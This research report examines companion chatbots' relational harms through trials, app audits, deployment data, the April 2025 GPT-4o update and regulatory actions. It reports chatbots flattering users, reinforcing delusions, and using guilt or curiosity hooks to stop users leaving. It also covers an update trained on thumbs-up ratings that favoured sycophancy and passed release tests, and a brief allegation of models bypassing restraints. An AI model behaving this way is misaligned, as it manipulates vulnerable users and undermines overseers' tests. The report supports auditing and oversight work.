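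One weakness is that participants knew which group they were in. Another is that 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this difference in dropout.

The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. Fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot can make a lonely person feel better, but a month of such conversations can still leave that person spending less time with friends. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. It compares well with doing nothing, but less well with talking to another person.

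### Flattering advice

Experiments on sycophancy give clearer results because researchers can make a chatbot more or less flattering without changing anything else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

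The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points and 1.0 to 1.3 points, in two experiments with 1,605 people who read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. It made no significant difference whether the tone was warm or machine-like, or whether the researchers told people that the reply came from a human or an AI. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine therefore seems unlikely to protect them from flattery.

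Participants also preferred the flattering version, rating its replies about 9% higher in quality, according to a preprint of the same research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. People who used a sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral version (a difference of 0.20 SD). Users of the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as before. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by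 the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

The chatbot in that trial had no memory between conversations, so a commercial companion that remembers its user might have a stronger effect. But the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so flattery could do more harm than in an ordinary chat.

None of these experiments involved people with delusions. A researcher could hardly assign someone in a paranoid crisis to a chatbot that agrees with him, so much of the evidence on the most dangerous forms of sycophancy has to come from tests with simulated users.

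### Replies to a user saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues combined a simulated-user test with experiments on people. They looked at the moment when a user tries to leave, which is easy to identify and gives the company a reason to interfere. Their audit of six companion apps worked as follows:

1. The researchers opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so that an app's memory of earlier runs would not affect the result.
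2. GPT-4o played the user. It started a casual conversation and kept it going for four exchanges.
3. The simulated user then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list.
4. The researchers recorded the app's reply and repeated the process until they had 200 replies from each app.
5. Two of the researchers independently checked each reply for six manipulative tactics and analysed only the replies on which they agreed.

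The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37% across the other five apps.

With 200 replies per app, random error is about 5 to 7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish PolyBuzz's rate from Chai's. Flourish's true rate is probably below 1.5%. On three of the apps, though, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a score partly depends on which characters they picked. A possessive reply might also suit a villain in a role play that the user had chosen.

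To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
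| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fell under more than one heading. The hint was the most effective tactic. People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. Curiosity explained much of that effect. With the other tactics, people often wrote back out of anger or politeness. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time under any of the tactics. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

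This fits the definition of manipulation well, since the reply kept people talking by exploiting an emotion, without making the conversation more enjoyable. The harm in a single case is slight, at most about 80 extra seconds. The experiment cannot show what happens when a companion someone has used for two years does this every night. The tactics could also hurt the company, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

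### A test of delusion reinforcement

The goodbye test, which needs only one reply, can be extended to test for delusion reinforcement by following a belief as it grows. For example, a company could test how its companion treats Daniel, a simulated user who comes to believe that a radio presenter is sending him secret messages.

1. A clinician helps to write Daniel's profile and the stages of his belief, from an odd coincidence to a plan to confront the presenter.
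2. An AI model plays Daniel for 40 messages and moves to the next stage at set points.
3. Testers run the conversation 50 times with different wording. They also run a matching conversation in which the user has a reasonable suspicion, such as that a neighbour has damaged his fence.
4. A grader labels each of the chatbot's replies according to whether it endorses the belief, adds to it, stays neutral, questions it or suggests help.
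5. Testers compare the share of endorsements at different points in the conversation, and between Daniel and the man with the fence.

The test compares early and late replies because an average can hide a decline. If the chatbot endorsed Daniel's belief in 5% of its first ten replies and 35% of its last ten, an overall rate of 15% or 20% would understate how often it did so when he was most at risk. The test also includes the man with the fence because a chatbot that doubted everyone would pass Daniel's case but would be useless as a companion.

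Designers also have to decide whether Daniel can change his mind. A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages from him, but he keeps his belief even after a reply that would have reassured a real person. Letting him respond to the chatbot's replies makes the test more realistic, but two chatbots may then be tested with quite different users.

Mehta and colleagues' labels for chat logs are a starting point, but they could miss a chatbot that tells the truth selectively, like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model. A grader therefore also needs to notice what the chatbot left out.

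### How far to trust an automated grader

Fifty conversations with 40 replies each contain 2,000 replies, so testers usually want a language model to grade them. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tried this for parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided attachments to a character. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude write 30 conversations: ten parasocial, ten sycophantic but not parasocial, and ten with neither quality. Claude then graded each conversation five times after every message.

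When all five votes had to agree, the grader flagged all ten parasocial conversations and no others. When three votes were enough, it also flagged six of the ten sycophantic conversations. When one vote was enough, it also flagged three more sycophantic conversations and three ordinary ones, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

The perfect score under the strictest rule is weak evidence. The same model family wrote the conversations and graded them, so both probably reflect the same idea of what a parasocial relationship looks like. No clinician or other person checked the labels. The signs are also less obvious in real users than in characters written to illustrate a problem.

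Scoring rules can mislead even when the labels are right. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy with an automated grader that they had checked against human raters. Their measure was the action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = explicit approvals ÷ (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

For statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the average approval rate was 47%, counting only replies that either approved or disapproved. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies did so, which means explicit approvals made up roughly a tenth of all replies. Both figures are legitimate, but an auditor who saw only one could badly misjudge the product.

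Graders can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. The two researchers in the goodbye audit agreed almost perfectly (0.91 or higher for every app, where 1 is complete agreement), but they were judging short replies against a list of tactics. Whether a reply would worsen a delusion is a clinical question, so a grader for the test with Daniel would need to be compared with several clinicians, who might well disagree with each other about when sympathy becomes endorsement.

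### Old scores and long conversations

Scores for particular models go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models of a similar age, including the Llama 3 family. The goodbye audit covers apps from 2025, and Kirk and colleagues' survey of 100 models also stops in 2025. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the scores cannot show whether a chatbot on sale at the end of 2026 is better or worse. They are most useful as a baseline for later runs of the same tests.

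Results from the experiments with people stay relevant longer than results from tests of models, because they measure how a behaviour affects people, whichever model produces it. If a future chatbot flatters its users as much as the one in the quarrel experiment, there is good reason to expect a similar effect. Researchers would still need to measure how often the new chatbot flatters them.

The evidence that behaviour worsens in long conversations also comes largely from older models, as with OpenAI's self-harm tests of GPT-4o. In the goodbye audit, the apps used manipulative tactics after only four exchanges, so a long history is not always necessary. A test of 40 messages is still much shorter than Soelberg's months of conversation, and simulating months of use cannot show whether a real person would neglect their job or family.

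A model may also detect that a conversation is artificial and behave better than it would with a customer. Testers can reduce this risk, though not eliminate it, by basing scripts on real conversations, with users' consent, and by testing the finished app, including its persona and memory.

### What an auditor could check now

An auditor needs a measure that two competent people would apply in the same way and that a company cannot easily satisfy without protecting its users. Work toward such measures is much further along for some of the five relational harms than for others.

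| Harm | What an auditor could check | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Share of goodbyes that receive a manipulative reply | Tests of other moments, such as a cancelled subscription or a plan to see friends |
| Mishandled crisis | Share of scripted crises in which the chatbot directs the user to help | A measure of whether repeated referrals do any good |
| Delusion reinforcement | Rate of endorsement at each stage of a long scripted conversation | Graders checked against clinicians, and an agreed limit |
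| Distress at change or withdrawal | Surveys of users before and after a change | A way to estimate distress before the company commits to the change |
| Dependency | Whether the company follows users over time, and how | A tested link between a chatbot's behaviour and later dependency |

Manipulation when users say goodbye is the behavior most ready to be audited. The test is cheap to run, the labels are reliable, experiments confirm that the tactics affect people, and Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid them altogether. But a company could pass by removing the tactics from goodbyes and applying the same pressure at other moments, so an auditor would need to test other moments too.

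Sycophancy is nearly as easy to measure, but choosing a limit is difficult. A companion that never took its user's side would be unbearable, and the trials do not establish how much agreement is too much.

Dependency is the furthest from having a usable test, because a simulated user cannot become dependent. Trials with real people can detect early signs, but they rely on volunteers' reports and last only a few weeks. Detecting a rise from 21% to 25% in the share of users with a warning sign, roughly the difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, also takes about 1,700 people in each group by the usual statistical rules. OpenAI or Character.AI could run such a trial, but a small app maker probably could not and would have to rely on research into similar products.

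## What data from deployed chatbots show

Trials can measure a chatbot's effects on people, but finding out how many users are in trouble requires data from products in use. Companies hold most of these data, so many of the largest studies are by the companies or by researchers who work with them. Published figures range from less than one in a thousand to one in three, largely because the studies count different things.

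### Shares of users and shares of messages

The most widely quoted estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI gave each estimate both as the share of weekly users who show a sign of trouble and as the share of messages that contain one.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, if 800 million use ChatGPT |
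|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

Later papers sometimes confuse shares of users with shares of messages. Fraser and colleagues write that about 0.15% of "interactions" involve suicidal ideation or intent, and calculate that this amounts to more than a million conversations a week. The 0.15% is a share of users, so the calculation gives 1.2 million people. Their total still holds as a minimum, since each of those people had at least one such conversation. But applying 0.15% to messages would give three times OpenAI's own estimate for messages.

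The difference between the rate per user and the rate per message matters for monitoring. Suppose 10,000 people send 50 messages each in a week. At OpenAI's rates for emotional attachment, 15 of them would show signs of it, in 150 of the 500,000 messages. A reviewer who read 1,000 messages at random would probably find none.

### Errors in counting rare events

OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates that may change significantly. When a condition is rare, even a good detector can flag more people wrongly than correctly. For example, if 700 in every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 999 wrongly. The company would then report a rate of 0.16% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to avoid missing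 real cases, but it gives no error rates for these estimates.

OpenAI also defined the categories, with advice from clinicians. Its definition of emotional reliance is close to dependency: exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But software can detect only what users type, so it would probably miss Owen and might wrongly count someone who joked about marrying ChatGPT.

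The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who do not use chatbots. The estimates are more useful as a measure of workload. Even if the true rates were half as high, the company would need a way to respond to hundreds of thousands of people every week.

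### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

Relational harm depends on the chatbot's replies as well as the user's distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied both sides of 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could reduce a user's autonomy by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or taking over their personal decisions.

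A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It also wrote summaries, which the software grouped by theme so researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. This category includes fabricating information as well as confirming delusions, so the figure is not a rate of delusion reinforcement. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

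These are shares of conversations and can't be converted into shares of people, because one person in crisis might have a single conversation of 200 messages while another starts a new one every hour.

The average also depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to reduce autonomy, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. The study did not include companion apps, but they have few coding conversations to lower the average, so their overall rate could be much higher than Claude's.

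Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the problem usually got worse as the conversation went on. Most users who adopted a false belief expressed continued belief in it rather than regret.

The ratings are reported with more decimal places than their precision justifies. When checked against human labels, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. But rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" would still be within one level, and such errors could considerably change a small severe rate. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

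Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not establish why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

### A small group of heavy users

Emotional use is concentrated among a few users. Besides its trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* analysed more than 3 million real conversations. It compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

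Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered the detectors for signs such as affection or seeking support. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. For most users, emotional content stayed level or declined over the weeks, but for a small group it increased. A company that tracked only the average would probably miss this group.

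As in the trial, users decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and the researchers knew too little about the heavy users' lives to tell whether it had changed them.

Studies that rely on volunteers have a similar problem, because people willing to share their chats may differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that 92.9% of participants who shared their chat histories had at least one companionship conversation, but this figure is a poor guide to chatbot users in general. A more useful result for a company planning an impact assessment is that 46.8% of people who said companionship was not their main purpose still described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship.

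In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum, the share of posts expressing attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025. The share about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. Some of this growth may reflect a greater willingness to post about these topics.

### Surveys of young people

Surveys produce much larger numbers. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion and 68% said they had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that over a third of respondents had an AI companion in an 11-country survey by the youth organisation Young Life. Most of that group found it easier to confide in the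 software than in some friends or relatives.

The Gallup figure is more than 200 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two do not conflict. Gallup counted young people who had used any AI for companionship, whether or not it harmed them, while OpenAI counted users of all ages whose messages in one week suggested an unhealthy attachment to a single product.

About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone else had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. This is evidence against the idea that AI companionship is mainly for people with no friends.

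Companion users also reported more loneliness, though Gallup could not tell which led to the other, or whether something else explained both. Nearly half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. For a company preparing an impact assessment, the surveys are good evidence that companionship is a foreseeable use among teenagers, but they don't measure how many are being harmed.

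### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Companies can also make these problems more or less common by changing the model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

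The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new model did well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared its results with those of the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mainly tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and it released the update.

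The release reached everyone by Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, but its process had counterparts to several of the standard's requirements and controls.

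| Requirement or control | OpenAI's counterpart | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Control of planned changes | Tests of individual changes, then of the combined model | The company expected a fairly subtle update, and the changes interacted |
| Testing before release | Automated tests, safety tests and hands-on trials | No release test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests mostly covered malicious users |
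| Release criteria | A launch decision based on all the results | Safety failures could block a launch, but an odd personality did not |
| Monitoring in use | Review of usage and feedback | It found the problem, but only after every user had the update |

An auditor could have found documented tests, a decision and a working rollback, but the company's measurements had a weakness. Users' ratings helped train the model and were also part of the A/B test, so an update trained to win approval had an advantage in the test. Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude's feedback data, where conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce users' autonomy received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

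The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before its work with MIT, which began in late 2024. By the following April, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its release process. A standard that named dependency or sycophancy as a subject for release testing might have led OpenAI to do so sooner.

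Part of the process worked. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of its mistakes. The software developer Simon Willison compared the account to a good report on a system outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). But this problem was easy to notice because the model changed for everyone at once. If a model drifted gradually over a year, users would see less contrast and have less to complain about.

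Withdrawing the update also did not make the earlier version of GPT-4o safe. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update was released, so it could not have contributed to his death.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. In October, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. These commitments address the gaps in the table, but one company made them after its own mistake, and the general standards don't require other companies to adopt them.

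### When a companion changes or disappears

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* includes a November 2024 survey with 4,076 replies. Both ordinary and heavy users seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so the result does not give a rate for all users.

In February 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role play from the app. Users reacted strongly, and Stanford Law School cited their complaints in its comment to NIST. The next month, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. An ordinary incident process would have found no malfunction, because the software was working as Luka intended.

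OpenAI faced similar complaints in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. It restored the older model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 is less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. If so, replacing the old model protected some users and distressed others, possibly including some of the same people. That would be a reason to prepare users before withdrawing a model, but not necessarily a reason to keep the old one. The public complaints show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long.

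Limits on use can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Sharma and colleagues describe people with severe reliance on Claude who worried about message limits and about losing their conversations. A company might treat a message limit as a way to manage computing costs and leave it out of its impact assessment.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI is the largest current test of what happens to users when a companion company fails. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid.

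*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for Character.ai's brand, website, apps and AI models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. A Disney affiliate won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sale still needs court approval, so Character Technologies remains the owner for now. The platform is due to keep operating under the buyer, which Dent (2026) calls a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

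The sale of Character.AI's app and business covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale, the new owner will receive adults' chat histories, according to Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (2026). It will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026).

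Most of the public argument has been about privacy. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale of user data, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

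If Character.AI were sold, an ombudsman could protect what users had told their companions in confidence, but would have no obvious reason to ask how users might react if the new owner altered or deleted those companions. NIST's advice to consider emotional entanglement when decommissioning a system would apply if Character.AI closed. It fits a sale less well, because the system would stay online while a company that users did not choose took control of its characters.

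## What regulators have investigated and penalised

Privacy law has dominated the argument over Character.AI's sale and was the basis for Italy's fine against Luka, which makes Replika. Most other official actions over chatbots used as companions are at an earlier stage. Regulators in the United States and Australia have ordered companies to answer questions, and American states have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI. The states' claims, like the families', are still allegations.

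Regulators can act against a company only under laws they can enforce, so the laws they have used give some idea of which relational harms existing rules can address.

### Italy's action against Luka

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to suspend Replika in the country in February 2023. It cited specific risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The authority also came close to describing relational harm when it warned that an app that intervenes in users' moods may increase the risks for people who are still growing up or emotionally fragile.

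The final decision, dated 10 April 2025, rests on narrower grounds. According to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Garante fined Luka €5 million for breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It made three main findings about the period up to 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing Replika users' data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
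- It had no age checks, either at registration or during use, although it said that minors were excluded.

The Garante found that Luka's newer age checks still had several weaknesses, and it ordered the company to comply. It also reserved the right to investigate separately whether Luka had a legal basis for using data throughout the life of the AI system behind Replika. The EDPB summary does not mention an appeal. Luka did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it to comment on the fine.

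These are findings rather than allegations, but none depends on what Replika said to anyone. Luka could have fixed all three problems and still offered adults the same companion. The age checks matter more for children, because a child who cannot open an account cannot become dependent on the companion.

The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly as well as lawfully, so an authority could argue in another case that it is unfair to use someone's confidences to keep them talking. The Garante did not argue this in its published findings against Luka.

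### Complaints to the FTC

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint about Replika with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The three advocacy groups accused Replika's developer, Luka, of marketing the app deceptively to vulnerable people and designing it to encourage emotional dependence. In June a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that presented themselves as therapists.

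The second complaint had an easier legal route because states already ban unlicensed therapy, while no comparable rule stops a company from making a companion that its users cannot leave. Neither filing shows that a company broke the law, since anyone can complain to the FTC and the agency does not have to act.

### The FTC's information orders

The FTC opened a broader inquiry on 11 September 2025, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka. According to the FTC, the companies had to explain how they:

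- make money from users' engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test for negative effects before release and monitor them afterwards
- reduce those effects, particularly for children
- inform users and parents about risks and intended audiences
- enforce their own rules, including age limits
- use or share personal information from conversations.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pressed for a study of how companion chatbots affect young people's social relationships, mental health and wellbeing. The orders come closer to addressing dependency than the Italian decision does. A company that measured harm only by counting prohibited messages would reveal this if it answered honestly. The question about engagement also concerns the company's business model, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not list as a source of risk.

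But the FTC used its 6(b) authority, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. A company would not break any rule by admitting that it had never measured dependency. The inquiry also focuses on children and teenagers, so it might not reveal much about adults like Owen. Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

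### Australia's notices to companion makers

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used a comparable power to send legal notices to the makers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, three of which the FTC had left out. The regulator asked the companies how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide or self-harm.

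The legal basis was the Online Safety Act, under which the government sets out what it expects of online services. A company can be fined for failing to answer a notice, but not for failing to meet the expectations. The notices mainly concern content that a reviewer could recognise in a transcript, and a companion chatbot could avoid all of it while still encouraging a lonely teenager to stay at home.

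### State attorneys general and Character.AI

US state attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to companies including Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI about chatbots having sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). That December, a coalition of 42 raised broader concerns, asking more than a dozen companies for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs.

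On 8 January 2026, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. It accused Character Technologies of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state relies on consumer protection law, and its complaint criticises the app's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Character Technologies had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, which probably removed the most direct danger to children but did not change the companions that adults used.

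Because the company is in bankruptcy, a state that won a penalty would have to compete with other creditors for payment, and an order to change the app would be of little use if the company had already sold it.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

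Deception and unfairness are separate grounds for a claim. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The state argues that ChatGPT is unfair because it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The distinction matters for companion chatbots because a company might correct a deception with an honest warning and leave the product unchanged, while an unfairness claim can challenge the product itself.

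Florida applies unfairness directly to relational harm. Its list of unfair practices includes features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", which is close to dependency. It also includes falsely presenting ChatGPT as having human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged, which is close to manipulation.

Florida also cites the same conduct in its deception claims, objecting to ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language. This part of the case seems weaker because it would cover almost any chatbot that calls itself "I", and users typically already know that they are not talking to a person. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that reminding them of this would do little against flattery.

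The state's evidence on dependency is mixed:

| Evidence Florida cites | What it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A Drexel University study of teenagers' online posts | Signs of all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse | Teenagers who post about overuse are not typical users |
| Simulations by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark | Chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom 90% of the time | The figure covers several chatbots, not only ChatGPT |
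| A Florida Atlantic University survey | 23% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured | It relies on what teenagers reported |
| The OpenAI and MIT trial | A link between longer daily use and dependence | Correlation only |

Clark's result is probably the most useful of these for judging a product's design, because a tester could repeat it on a new model.

OpenAI's intentions are also in dispute. Florida alleges that the company designed sycophancy to draw users into longer conversations and more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update describes a mistake that its tests missed. The state may not have to prove a deliberate plan, because under Florida law a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. For the same reason, an internal study showing that some users were becoming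 dependent could count against a company that did nothing about it.

### What Florida wants a court to order

Florida is seeking damages, permanent injunctions and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. For children under 13, it sets out in detail what it wants OpenAI to do with their data:

1. Give parents written notice of what it collects and how it uses it.
2. Obtain verifiable parental consent.
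3. Let parents review the data and refuse further use.
4. Stop requiring children to disclose more than an activity needs.
5. Protect the data's confidentiality and security.

These duties come from federal rules on children's privacy. Florida is trying to enforce those rules indirectly, by arguing that breaking them is an unfair practice under state law.

On compulsive use, the state asks the court only to forbid practices that violate Florida law. It proposes no limit on flattery, no test for dependency and no duty to follow users over time. A judge who agreed with Florida would still have to work out what OpenAI should change, which neither the law nor the general AI standards specify.

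In September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The grounds are mostly about security, such as models bypassing restraints and gaining unauthorised access to websites (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion also alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without parental consent. Florida's request for a quick remedy relied heavily on intrusions and data collection, which are easier to document than a damaging relationship.

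OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Florida and other states on "pragmatic AI policies" for the whole industry.

### The eight lawsuits of October 2026

In June 2026 a coalition led by New York and California began investigating OpenAI's effects on children, older people and other vulnerable users. The investigation covers user engagement as well as data and safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

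On 14 October, eight other states each sued OpenAI in their own state courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. The states also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others.

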